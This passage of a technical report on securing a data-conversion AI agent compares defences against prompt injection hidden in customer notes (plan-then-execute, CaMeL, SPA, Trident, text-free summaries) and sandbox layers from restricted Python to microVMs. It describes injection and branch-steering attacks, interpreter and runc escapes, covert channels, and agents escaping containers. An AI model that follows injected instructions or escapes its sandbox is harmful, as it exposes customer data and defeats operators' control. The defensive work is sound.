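| The file a path leads to | Open the file once and pass on the open handle |
| PyArrow and other packages | Fix exact versions and hashes in a prepared image |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The gate stores the hash with its approval. The executor hashes the code it is about to submit and stops if the result differs from the stored hash. This also covers the retry loop, because a rewritten convert.py has a new hash and needs a new approval. Hashing 2 GB of orders takes seconds, and the executor can do it while copying the file.

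A file handle is the operating system's reference to a file that a program has already opened. Changing the path afterwards doesn't affect the handle, whereas a program that uses the path looks it up again each time. A handle doesn't stop someone with write access from editing the file, so the private copy has to be read-only as well. If a system must check paths, Anthropic advises following symbolic links first and checking where they lead.

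Fischer and colleagues use a single fixed image and allow no package installation. This approach doesn't work for a tool hosted by another company, because that company can change the tool at any time after approval.

Instructing the model is a weaker remedy than comparing two hashes, because ordinary software can do the comparison without depending on how a model interprets a request. *Mind the Gap* (2025) rewrites users' requests so that an agent acts in a single step or confirms the current state immediately before acting. According to Rashidi, this and two other measures together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

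### A fixed tool instead of generated code

The gate would have much less to check if the agent didn't write code at all. An engineer could turn the batch script into a tool called `convert_csv_to_parquet`, and the planner would supply only the arguments:

```json
{
  "tool": "convert_csv_to_parquet",
  "input": "orders.csv",
  "output": "orders.parquet",
  "column_types": {
    "order_id": "int64",
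    "customer_email": "string",
    "postcode": "string",
    "referrer_id": "int64",
    "amount": "decimal(10,2)",
    "note": "string"
  }
}
```

Ordinary software can check every argument. The input must be a file that the broker has already delivered, so a web address is invalid. The types must come from a short list, and the column names must match the file's first line. The program is part of the fixed image, so an engineer can review and test it once. The planner can still choose the wrong type for postcode, but the mistake now appears on a line that the shop's analyst can understand. An attacker who influences the planner can do little more than choose bad types.

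The tool still needs a sandbox because PyArrow reads text that customers typed, and a bug in its CSV reader could let an attacker take control of the process with a malicious file.

The argument for generated code is that tasks vary. Pigment, whose agent answers open-ended questions about business data, chose it because the alternative was a dedicated tool for each new capability. Its trial convinced the company that the planned release wouldn't be viable without code execution. Even CSV files vary a good deal. One supplier separates fields with semicolons, another writes decimal commas, and a third puts a title above the column names. An engineer can add an argument to a conversion tool for each case, but with enough arguments the tool becomes a small programming language that needs its own checks.

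Converting the orders file is a common and well-defined job, so the fixed tool is the better choice. The shop can keep generated code available for files the tool can't handle, and apply the stricter checks only then. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* describes the opposite order, in which the agent writes a program first and falls back on a fixed retrieval function if the program breaks the rules or runs out of time. That order suits questions that are hard to predict, but the shop would have to vet new code every time someone wanted the same conversion.

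## Can the plan be protected from instructions hidden in the data?

The planner would choose column types more reliably if it could read some rows of orders.csv. A single postcode with a leading zero would show that the column should be text. But the rows include customers' notes, and an instruction in a note, such as one to upload the finished file to an outside address, could end up as code in convert.py.

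### Fixing the steps before reading the data

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the planner writes all the steps before it reads any untrusted data, and the executor carries them out without adding any. In the ordinary agent loop, by contrast, each tool result can influence the model's next action. The orders job would run like this:

1. The agent's software gives the planner the user's request, the tool descriptions and the column names, but no rows.
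2. The planner writes the one-step plan and convert.py.
3. The policy gate checks both and records the script's hash.
4. The executor copies orders.csv into the sandbox and runs the script. No model reads the notes.
5. The executor collects orders.parquet and reports success to the user.

In a strict version, a failed run ends the job. A less strict version sends the planner only an error code from a fixed list, such as "out of memory", because a full error message might contain text from a note.

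Del Rosario and colleagues use the term control-flow integrity for this protection, which stops text in the data from adding a step or changing the order of the steps. In one variant, a person validates the plan before the executor starts, and a "refiner", who may be the same person or another model, fixes any problems. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a planner that, before finalizing the plan, prompts the user for any security-critical value it can't get from an authorized source. The orders planner could prompt the analyst to say whether postcodes may start with zero. The analyst can open the file and check the sample rows, so the model doesn't need to read them.

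A fixed plan still lets attackers influence the values that pass through it. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, an agent plans to find a company report online and email a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can't add a step, but can get a phishing message into the email. The orders job has less to corrupt, because the notes are supposed to reach the Parquet file unchanged. The job would be riskier if the plan also emailed a receipt to any address found in a note, because the customer would then choose an argument of the email tool.

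Data can also decide which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses the term "branch steering" for attacks in which the attacker uses misleading content to push the agent onto a harmful path that the plan already contains. Suppose the orders plan sends the file to a support company whenever the conversion fails. A customer could then trigger the upload by writing a note that makes the conversion fail, without injecting any instruction.

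### Tracking where data may go

Information-flow control labels data by origin or secrecy and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. It divides the work between two models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the plan as a Python program. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools.

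A custom interpreter that supports only part of Python runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may receive it, and keeps these records when the program combines values. Before every tool call, it checks the arguments against a policy for that tool and ends the run if the check fails. For example, a policy may forbid emailing anything derived from private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

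*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a more restricted language for plans. A plan is a JSON list with six kinds of step: load a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a collection. Arguments can contain only fixed values and references to earlier results, with no arithmetic or text templates, so a checker can trace every value through the plan without running it.

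Each value in SPA has a confidentiality label, *C*, and an integrity label, *I*. Two levels of each are enough for the orders job: public or private, and untrusted or trusted. A result is private if any of its inputs is private, and untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. A quarantined model's summary of an untrusted note is therefore untrusted too. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

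*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

In other words, the destination must be cleared for data this secret, and the data must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. Here is a plan with one allowed flow and one forbidden one, in simplified notation and with invented tools:

```json
{"steps": [
  {"type": "tool", "tool": "read_csv",
   "args": {"file": "orders.csv"}, "output": "table"},
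  {"type": "tool", "tool": "write_parquet",
   "args": {"data": "$table", "file": "orders.parquet"}},
  {"type": "tool", "tool": "upload",
   "args": {"data": "$table", "address": "files.example"}}
]}
```

The table contains customers' addresses and text that customers typed, so the shop's policy labels it private and untrusted.

| Destination | Accepts | Label of the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
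| Local Parquet file | Private data, trusted or not | Private, untrusted | Allowed |
| Outside address | Only public, trusted data | Private, untrusted | Refused |

The upload would fail even if the shop accepted untrusted data there, because the table is private. A planner that never saw the notes could still plan such an upload by mistake, or because of a malicious tool description, which it reads before planning.

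SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it, so this plan wouldn't produce a Parquet file either. The planner gets no second attempt, since it might otherwise keep revising a harmful plan until one version passed. If a message to the user contains forbidden data, SPA blanks out the data and still runs the plan. CaMeL instead checks each call when the program reaches it, so orders.parquet would already exist when the upload failed.

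SPA applies one rule to all of a tool's arguments. The Parquet writer has to accept untrusted rows, so it would also accept a file name taken from a customer's note. CaMeL's policies can instead require a particular argument to come from a trusted source. The orders job can avoid the problem by having the executor choose the output path.

Labels must also cover decisions. For example, a plan might request a public web page only if a certain person is in the table. The request contains no customer data, but it reveals that the person is a customer. SPA blocks it because every step inside a branch inherits the label of the branch's condition. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind.

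Both systems treat a PyArrow script as a single tool call and don't trace values inside it. The shop can label everything that comes out of convert.py private and untrusted, but this works only if the sandbox guarantees that the data has no other way out. SPA can run a tool in a container with no network access and a read-only file system.

### Attack results and lost tasks

Both systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated offices, banks, Slack workspaces and travel agencies. In the attacked runs, tool results contain an attacker's instructions. Girrens and Wang ran SPA on the 97 normal tasks and 949 attacked ones, with attacks that used knowledge of the correct sequence of tools. *Trident* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports tests of CaMeL with its policies turned on, with 909 attacked runs per model.

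| Test on AgentDojo | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SPA without labels, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| SPA with labels, GPT-5.4 nano | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| No defence, GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 34.1% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| No defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 0.0% |

SPA without labels still fixes the plan in advance, and only four attacks got past it. Adding labels stopped those four but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The checker rejected about 53% of plans, typically because they passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Many legitimate jobs do that, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

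No AgentDojo attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 without CaMeL, so CaMeL had none to prevent. This doesn't show that the model is immune, since AgentDojo uses standard attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attacks in a large competition exposed weaknesses in every leading model tested.

Some of the tasks are lost because the model programs poorly. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7, which often wrote a valid program that fetched the data and then stopped. Stronger models lose fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without its data policies on industrial maintenance tasks shared by several agents. It lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Even these results required full descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planner had to write code for output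 it would never see.

The same study found that 0.2% of attacks succeeded on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, even though each agent ran CaMeL. In each successful attack, one agent had pasted untrusted data into its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. A reporting agent at the shop could make the same mistake by quoting a customer's note when it requests a conversion. In the study, sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped all the attacks.

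### A summary instead of sample rows

The planner still needs some information about the columns. Trusted code can read the whole file and send a summary with no free text in it:

| Column | Characters | Longest value | Leading zeros | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postcode | Digits only | 1–8 | Yes | No |
| referrer_id | Digits only | 16–18 | No | Yes |
| amount | Digits and a decimal point | 1–8 | No | No |
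| note | Other | Over 18 | No | Yes |

This is enough to avoid both of the draft's mistakes. Postcodes must be text, and referrer identifiers need a type that can hold 16 digits exactly and still mark blanks. The summary can be more reliable than sample rows. If one postcode in twenty starts with zero, 20 random rows will include none of them 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Attackers can influence the summary only slightly. *Trident* measures this influence in bits, with a choice among *k* fixed answers carrying at most log₂ *k* bits. With four options for the characters, four length ranges and two yes-or-no answers, each column carries at most 6 bits and the whole file at most 36. That is about as much as five typed characters, and the attacker can't use it to spell out an instruction. The shop's own system wrote the column names here, but a supplier could hide an instruction in a file's header.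 The code can replace names written by a supplier with column_1, column_2 and so on.

*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea, mainly to protect privacy. Its system turns local files into records with fixed fields, such as the file's kind, role and size (small, medium or large). A planner in the cloud receives only these records and a list of permitted operations. Local software then checks the plan and runs it on the real files.

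The test had 60 invented tasks in ten fields of work. The score measured how closely the planner's choice of operations matched the expected one, with 1 as a perfect match. With the model Kimi K2.5, the score fell from 0.843 when the planner saw everything to 0.808 with PlanTwin. With Gemini 3 Flash, it fell more, from 0.832 to 0.689. None of the sensitive items reached the planner. Yu and colleagues argue that PlanTwin also leaves less room for prompt injection, but they didn't test this. The score also doesn't show how often a planner would choose a wrong column type, and PlanTwin's records would be too coarse for that choice.

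SPA compares planning with and without the data more directly. In a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests, Girrens and Wang let later planners see either stored results or just descriptions of them. Seeing the results raised task success from 62.5% to 65.9% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%. Task success rose by 25 points on banking tasks but fell by 20 on travel tasks.

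Summaries that include text give weaker protection. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), trusted code shortens each text field to 512 characters and replaces details such as email addresses, but an injected instruction can easily fit in that space. SecureClaw relies on a separate executor to refuse unauthorized actions, and 0.64% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded.

A summary without text includes only what its programmer thought to include. It might not show that a supplier writes "n/a" for missing prices, or that 03/04/2026 means 3 April. A quarantined model could read sample rows and choose each column's type from a fixed list. A malicious note in those rows could make it choose the wrong type, but couldn't add an upload to the plan.

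### When the plan depends on the data

Many data jobs can't be planned before a model has seen the data. For example, a supplier's CSV file may contain two tables, one after the other. An agent in the ordinary loop could notice this and change its approach, but a fixed plan may fail or produce a wrong file. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw similar errors in several runs, where an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or period. The fixed program then continued with that data.

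AgentDojo understates this problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require new planning along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduced 60 tasks that all require it, and found that CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of them. *Trident* found the same with its own 45 tasks, in nearly all of which part of the plan depends on the data. CaMeL completed 7.4% of them with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Sonnet 4.5, and no attack succeeded. In 574 of the 1,215 GPT-4.1 runs, with and without attacks, CaMeL's policy blocked a call that contained nothing from an attacker.

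*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes plans with branches for situations that the planner expects. A plan for converting an orders file could include one branch for comma separators and another for semicolons. But nobody can foresee every oddity in a file, and each extra branch gives an attacker another path to steer the agent towards.

The Trident system lets the planner revise its plan but limits how much information it receives from the data. The planner sends questions to a quarantined model and gets back either an answer from a fixed set of options or a reference to free text, which it can pass to a tool but not read. Another model writes the permissions before any model reads untrusted data, and ordinary software checks every action. If the answers carry at most *β* bits and the success-or-failure signals at most *σ* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(*β*+*σ*) sequences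 of visible actions. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of this limit.

The limit isn't very restrictive in practice. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, which allows at least 16 million sequences. Even one bit can be enough to select a harmful action if the permissions allow it. The bit budgets never took effect in the main tests, where the protection came from hiding the text, restricting actions and asking the user.

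Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the 45 tasks, depending on the model. Between 3.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved every request, and none did if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. The rate for real users would fall in between. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, but Trident asks only about once per task and marks untrusted values, which may help users catch attacks. Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 per task, compared with at most $0.045 for an undefended agent.

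Another approach, in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), keeps the ordinary loop and uses a programming language's type system to block forbidden data flows. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL.

The orders job needs none of this machinery, because one summary gives the planner enough to write the script. A request such as "find out why customers are complaining" is harder, because a model has to read the notes. The shop can let a quarantined model sort them into fixed categories, but that may miss a complaint nobody expected. If the analyst wants an open-ended answer, the agent that reads the notes should have no network access, no credentials and no permission to change the orders. Even with those limits, a malicious note could distort the answer.

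## What isolates the code while it runs, and how strong is the isolation?

Rules such as "read one file" and "use no network" work only if some software enforces them while the code runs. To open a file or use a network, Python has to make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open orders.csv, PyArrow calls `openat` with the file's path. The kernel checks whether the process may read the file and, if so, returns a handle. To open a network connection, code calls `socket` and then `connect` with an address.

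Sandboxes intervene at different points along this route. Some check the code inside Python, before it makes any system call. Others add rules to the kernel or put another kernel between the code and the host (the machine that runs the sandbox).

| Layer | What decides | What an attacker has to defeat | Does PyArrow run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python interpreter | Checks inside the Python process | The checks | Only if the interpreter supports compiled packages |
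| Linux namespaces, seccomp and Landlock | The host's kernel | The rules or the host's kernel | Yes |
| Container | The host's kernel | The rules, the host's kernel or the software that starts containers | Yes |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute kernel, then the host's kernel | Yes |
| MicroVM, a small virtual machine | A separate Linux kernel and the virtual devices attached to it | That kernel, then the virtualization software | Yes |
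| WebAssembly with Pyodide | Functions that a JavaScript program supplies | Those functions or the WebAssembly engine | Yes, in a special build |

### Restrictions inside Python

A restricted interpreter, such as the one in Hugging Face's agent library smolagents, refuses operations that aren't on a list of allowed operations. If the list leaves out `open` and the `socket` module, plain Python code can't open orders.csv or connect to a network. But the process still has all the agent's permissions, so either request would be granted if it reached the kernel.

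Programmers have kept finding ways around such lists because Python's objects are connected. An object refers to its class, a class to related classes, and a function to the module that defined it. Code that starts from a harmless object may be able to follow these references to an object that can open files. The interpreter has to block every such path and still leave enough of the language for ordinary programs to run.

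Python used to include two modules for restricted execution, rexec and Bastion. Its developers disabled both in version 2.3, in 2003, because of security holes with no easy fix, and removed them in Python 3. Victor Stinner, a core Python developer, tried again with pysandbox. After three years of work, Stinner concluded in 2013 that the design was broken. The protections had also made ordinary programming difficult; for example, code couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary. Stinner recommended putting the whole Python process in a sandbox instead.

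Agent libraries have since run into the same problem. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes an escape from the smolagents interpreter. The interpreter checked code before and during execution, but attackers could use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host. Tenable's *CVE-2025-5120* gives 1.17.0 as the fixed version. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) then reported another escape in versions before 1.21.0. The interpreter didn't fully check the specially named attributes that Python uses for its internal links. To exploit this, an attacker had to use prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code.

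A restricted interpreter such as STELP's can pass a fixed set of test programs and still have gaps that nobody has found yet.

PyArrow adds another difficulty, because much of it is compiled C++ code that makes its own system calls. The interpreter can block the call to `open_csv`, but once it lets the call through, it can't control what the compiled code does. Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four agents they tested. The code that checked file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input, so an attacker who took over the input-processing code could bypass the access checks.

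Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, wrote a new interpreter called Monty and argues that many agents don't need a full sandbox. Monty supports only a small part of Python, which gives attackers less to exploit. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, it will never support packages such as pandas and NumPy, so PyArrow can't run there either. Version 1.7.0, which Pydantic (2026) released in November, always runs code in separate worker processes. Monty could suit a planner that only needs to call the fixed `convert_csv_to_parquet` tool, since the tool can run in another sandbox.

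### Namespaces, seccomp and Landlock

Rules in the Linux kernel also cover compiled code. Namespaces give a process its own view of the system. A file-system namespace prepared for the orders job contains only orders.csv, the software and the output directory, so the process can't open anything else. An empty network namespace has no route to the outside, so `connect` fails too.

Seccomp filters system calls and can, for example, refuse every call to `socket`. It can't distinguish opening orders.csv from opening a password file, though, because the program passes the path as a location in memory, and the filter can't read the text stored there.

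Landlock can make that distinction. It lets a process permanently give up access to all files and TCP ports except those on a list. The file rules were added in Linux 5.13 and the TCP rules in Linux 6.7, according to slides from Landlock (2025), so an older server may support only some of them. Landlock has no rules for UDP, which carries most name lookups, so it can't block all network access by itself.

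### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng (2026) combine Landlock and seccomp in Sandlock, a tool for developers who run agents on their own computers. They assume the agent may run code influenced by an attacker or read data an attacker controls, on a machine that also holds source code and login keys. They trust the kernel, Sandlock itself and the software that runs the agent.

Sandlock converts every rule it can settle in advance into a Landlock or seccomp rule. If convert.py is allowed to read orders.csv, the kernel permits the `openat` call without involving Sandlock again. When a decision depends on details known only at the time of the call, such as the address the program is trying to reach, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

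The orders policy permits no destinations, so any connection attempt fails. If it permitted one, the supervisor would copy the requested address, check the copy and use it to make the connection itself. Malicious code therefore couldn't change the address after the check, which avoids the kind of time-of-check flaw that affected OpenClaw.

None of this needs administrator rights, because Linux lets any process restrict itself and the processes it starts. Sandlock now requires Linux 6.12, though an early version ran on 5.13. On an older kernel, it refuses to start rather than enforce weaker rules.

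Sandlock also works without cgroups, the kernel feature that containers use to limit memory and processor time. Instead, the supervisor counts the address space a program requests, so, as with GlucoAgent's memory limit, it could stop the batch script before the script has used 1 GB. The process limit doesn't count threads, so it could be much lower than the manifest's 32. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for buggy code but say cgroups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

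Sandlock can also connect programs that have different permissions. One program with no network access could read the customers' notes and pass categories to a second program that has network access but can't open the file. Sandlock doesn't check what passes between them, so the first program, if compromised, could still send customers' addresses to the second.

Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on a six-core workstation. A trivial command took about 6 ms in Sandlock, 5 ms more than without it. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker, a container system. The database server Redis handled about 75,000 requests per second with or without Sandlock, and roughly 76% of that in Docker. Passing network traffic through the supervisor increased a typical round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds.

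The security test was much smaller. Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten cases, but these were simple, such as an attempt to read a forbidden file, and included no serious attempts to break out. Wang also works for the company that develops Sandlock.

The threat model excludes kernel bugs, attackers who already have administrator rights, and attempts to exhaust resources shared by the whole kernel. It also excludes side channels, which leak data through effects such as timing. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for services that run hostile code from many customers on the same machines.

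### A container that enforces the manifest

A container combines namespaces, seccomp and cgroups with an image, which is a packaged file system containing the software. A program called a container runtime sets these up, and the host's kernel then allows or denies each `openat` and `connect` call.

The script below enforces the orders manifest with Docker. It assumes the broker has put the approved files in /jobs/42, and that /jobs/42/out is a separate, empty 2.5 GB file system that user 10001 can write to. The separate file system limits the size of the output, because Docker's memory and processor options don't limit how much a container writes to a mounted directory.

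```bash
options=(
  --detach --name job42
  --pull never              # use only an image already on this machine
  --network none            # no connections and no name lookups
  --read-only               # make the installed software read-only
  --ipc none                # remove the writable shared-memory area
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/42/orders.csv,dst=/input/orders.csv,readonly
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/42/convert.py,dst=/code/convert.py,readonly
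  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/42/out,dst=/output   # the place for output
  --user 10001:10001        # run as an ordinary user
  --cap-drop ALL            # remove administrator powers
  --security-opt no-new-privileges   # and prevent the code regaining them
  --memory 1g --memory-swap 1g       # 1 GB of memory and no swap space
  --cpus 1
  --pids-limit 32           # processes and threads together
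  --env OMP_NUM_THREADS=1   # limit PyArrow's calculation threads
  --log-opt max-size=1m     # keep printed output from filling the disk
)
docker run "${options[@]}" "$IMAGE" python /code/convert.py

# Print the return code, or stop the job after 120 seconds
timeout 120 docker wait job42 || docker kill job42

# Pass on only the last 500 bytes of printed output
docker logs job42 2>&1 | tail -c 500
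docker rm job42
```

The script doesn't need to remove the executor's environment variables because Docker doesn't pass them to the container. It leaves Docker's default seccomp filter on. `$IMAGE` should identify the approved image by its hash.

The thread setting matters because `--cpus 1` limits processor time but doesn't hide the server's other cores. On a 64-core server, PyArrow could try to start a thread for each core and exceed the limit of 32. The timer runs outside the container, where the code can't interfere with it.

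The operator must never mount Docker's control socket in the container. Code with access to that socket could start another container with full access to the host.

Bubblewrap, a small tool that sets up namespaces, can enforce the file and network rules without administrator rights. It doesn't limit memory, so the operator would need another tool for that.

Some containers are less restricted than this. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five sandbox products in their default configurations. One product, Daytona, starts containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default seccomp filter. Operators would have to change Daytona's source code to add five of the seven protections examined.

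The container runtime can also have flaws. Rashidi describes one in runc, the runtime that Docker uses. Runc left open a handle to a directory on the host, which a specially prepared container could use to reach the host's files. Installing an updated version of runc fixed the flaw.

### gVisor and microVMs

According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, Docker's default filter unconditionally allows 361 system calls. Each call runs code in the host's kernel, and a bug in that code could let an attacker escape the container. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and therefore its bugs.

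gVisor, developed at Google, puts a substitute kernel called Sentry between the code and the host. When PyArrow calls `openat`, Sentry looks up orders.csv among the sandbox's files and gets the contents from the host. A `connect` call goes to Sentry's own network software, which has no outside network in this job. Sentry may make only 84 kinds of system call to the host. An attacker who takes over Sentry still has to find a bug in the host's kernel that those calls can reach.

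A microVM has its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. A program on the host, such as Firecracker, gives the microVM a few virtual devices. PyArrow's `openat` call goes to the guest kernel, which reads orders.csv from a virtual disk. The host attaches this disk as read-only, so an attacker who takes over only the guest kernel can't change the original file. The host doesn't attach a network card, so `connect` fails.

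To reach the host, the attacker must also find a flaw in Firecracker or in the host's virtualization code. Firecracker's filter permits only 55 kinds of system call. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, and that E2B and Vercel use it for agent sandboxes.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a short pandas and NumPy program 100 times in each product and counted the kinds of system call that reached the host. They also ran 28 checks for host details visible inside the sandbox.

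| Product | Type | Kinds of system call | Details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 |

Daytona's leaks included the serial numbers of the host's disks. The system-call counts indicate how much of the host's kernel the sandbox uses, but not how many bugs that part of the kernel contains.

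The strength of a microVM's isolation depends on how its operator configures and updates it, and the products differed in both. microsandbox had no seccomp filter on its virtualization software. Arrakis let guest programs use the controls for creating more virtual machines, which gives attackers more code to target. E2B's self-hosted version had kept the same default Firecracker release for 399 days.

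The test didn't include PyArrow, but pandas and NumPy are also compiled packages, and they ran in all five products.

### WebAssembly and Pyodide

WebAssembly is a program format that runs inside another program, such as a web browser or Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers. WebAssembly code can't make system calls itself and can only call functions that the surrounding program supplies. Pyodide is a version of Python for WebAssembly. In *PEP 776*, a Python design document, Chatham (2025) says that the WebAssembly builds are the only supported platforms that "offer any meaningful sandboxing".

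When convert.py opens orders.csv in Pyodide, a JavaScript function looks for the file in a virtual file system. In a browser, this file system is normally in memory and starts without any of the user's files. But Pyodide's command-line version for Node.js mounts the host's whole file system, so the script could open any file that the user can.

Network access also depends on the surrounding program. Python's ordinary sockets don't work in Pyodide, but urllib3, a common library for web requests, can send requests through JavaScript. Python code can also call JavaScript functions directly, so the operator has to restrict the JavaScript side as well to enforce the manifest.

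Anaconda's *pyarrow* lists a January 2026 build of PyArrow 22.0.0 for Pyodide. Apache Arrow's *Cross compiling for WebAssembly with Emscripten* says such builds will probably need threads turned off. This build uses 32-bit addresses, which limit the program to 4 GB of memory. The draft script might need 4.3 GB or more, so it may not fit. The batch script should fit, but an in-memory file system would also have to hold both files, as Pigment's RAM disks would. Pyodide is better suited to small files that an analyst converts in a browser.

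### Start-up, speed and memory

Published measurements come from different machines and programs, so small differences between them mean little. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents an operating system for short-lived jobs, measured the time until a small web server answered its first request.

| Layer | Typical start-up | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | *Nanvix* |
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Wang and Zheng |
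| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | *Nanvix* |
| gVisor | 161 ms | *Nanvix* |
| Docker | About 260 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Firecracker, booting Linux | 1,055 ms | *Nanvix* |

A snapshot is a saved copy of the memory of a machine or program that has already started. The *Nanvix* figures include setting up a network device, which the orders job doesn't need. The Sandlock and Docker figures are for a trivial command.

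The orders job should take about 40 seconds, so booting a new Firecracker machine adds less than 3%. The delay matters more for an agent that runs many short scripts. At these speeds, startup for 50 scripts would take 53 seconds with new Firecracker machines, 3.5 seconds with Firecracker machines started from snapshots, or 0.3 seconds with Sandlock.

Loading libraries can take longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that importing pandas, the machine-learning library PyTorch or the language-processing library NLTK took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds each, even with the library's code already compiled to bytecode. Restoring a snapshot with the library already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

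The system keeps a small set of snapshots with different packages loaded, and for each script it picks the one with the lowest expected start-up time. That time is about 0.32 seconds, plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte of loaded packages, plus the time to import any missing packages. A snapshot with 100 MB of packages would therefore take about 0.63 seconds to restore.

Sivaraman and colleagues replayed an agent's code from 1,084 data-analysis tasks. In the sandboxes supplied with the benchmarks, the replay took 4.40 hours, including 1.23 hours for start-up and imports. With prepared snapshots, which run under gVisor, start-up and imports took 0.14 hours and the total fell to 3.35 hours. So for an agent that runs many short scripts, prepared snapshots may save more time than switching to weaker isolation.

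WebAssembly can start quickly too. *Kirin* (2026) started about 720 small WebAssembly services in a test where Docker started 180. Those programs were much smaller than Pyodide, which has to load a Python interpreter and its packages. Cloudflare, which runs customers' Python code on Pyodide, also uses snapshots. In its own tests with common packages, its service started 2.4 times as fast as Amazon's Lambda did without its snapshot feature.

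Once the code is running, calculations are about as fast in a container, gVisor or a microVM as in an ordinary process, but communication is slower. In *Nanvix*'s tests, a small web request took 121 microseconds with an ordinary process, 240 with Firecracker and 387 with gVisor. PyArrow reads orders.csv in about 1,900 blocks, so even if gVisor added 0.1 milliseconds to each read, the conversion would take only about 0.2 seconds longer.

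Each microVM needs extra memory for its own kernel. *Nanvix* reports that a small web server used about ten times as much memory in an ordinary Linux microVM as in Nanvix's stripped-down version. The extra memory matters most on a server that runs many small sandboxes at once. For the orders job, a 1 GB microVM should be enough for the guest kernel and the batch script. E2B's default machine in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test had only about 500 MB, which would be tight.

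Other jobs on the server can also affect speed. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) timed memory allocation for 80 minutes while adding a competing program every ten minutes. Allocation in the container slowed as the load grew. gVisor was slower from the beginning and also slowed further. Firecracker stayed steady because it had obtained its memory from the host at the start. Such slowdowns could also be used as covert channels.

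### Is a hardened container enough?

iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues against running untrusted code on a shared kernel at all, because a single kernel bug is enough for an escape and new ones appear often. It also warns that user namespaces may make things worse. These let a process have administrator powers inside a container but not on the host. However, they also let ordinary programs reach kernel features that are normally reserved for administrators, and some of those features have had serious bugs.

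In tests that Rashidi surveys, capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in containers. Agents also escaped from a container during the July 2026 incident. An operator therefore can't assume that an escape requires a skilled human attacker, although the tests don't show how often models would escape from a patched and carefully configured container.

The case for a hardened container is that it removes many of these opportunities. The script above gives the code no network, credentials or administrator powers, and it keeps a seccomp filter in place. An attacker can use a kernel bug only if the system calls the filter permits can reach it. Containers are also easier to run, because a microVM needs hardware virtualization, which some rented servers don't offer, and adds another kernel to keep updated. *SideKernel*, which uses microVMs, acknowledges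 that security also depends on how well each tool is built.

How much isolation the shop needs depends on what else is on the server. A hardened container is reasonable for the fixed conversion tool if the machine is patched and holds no credentials or other customers' data. If the executor keeps its storage credentials on the same machine, code that escapes could expose every file those credentials give access to. Moving the credentials elsewhere would reduce the damage under any of these designs.

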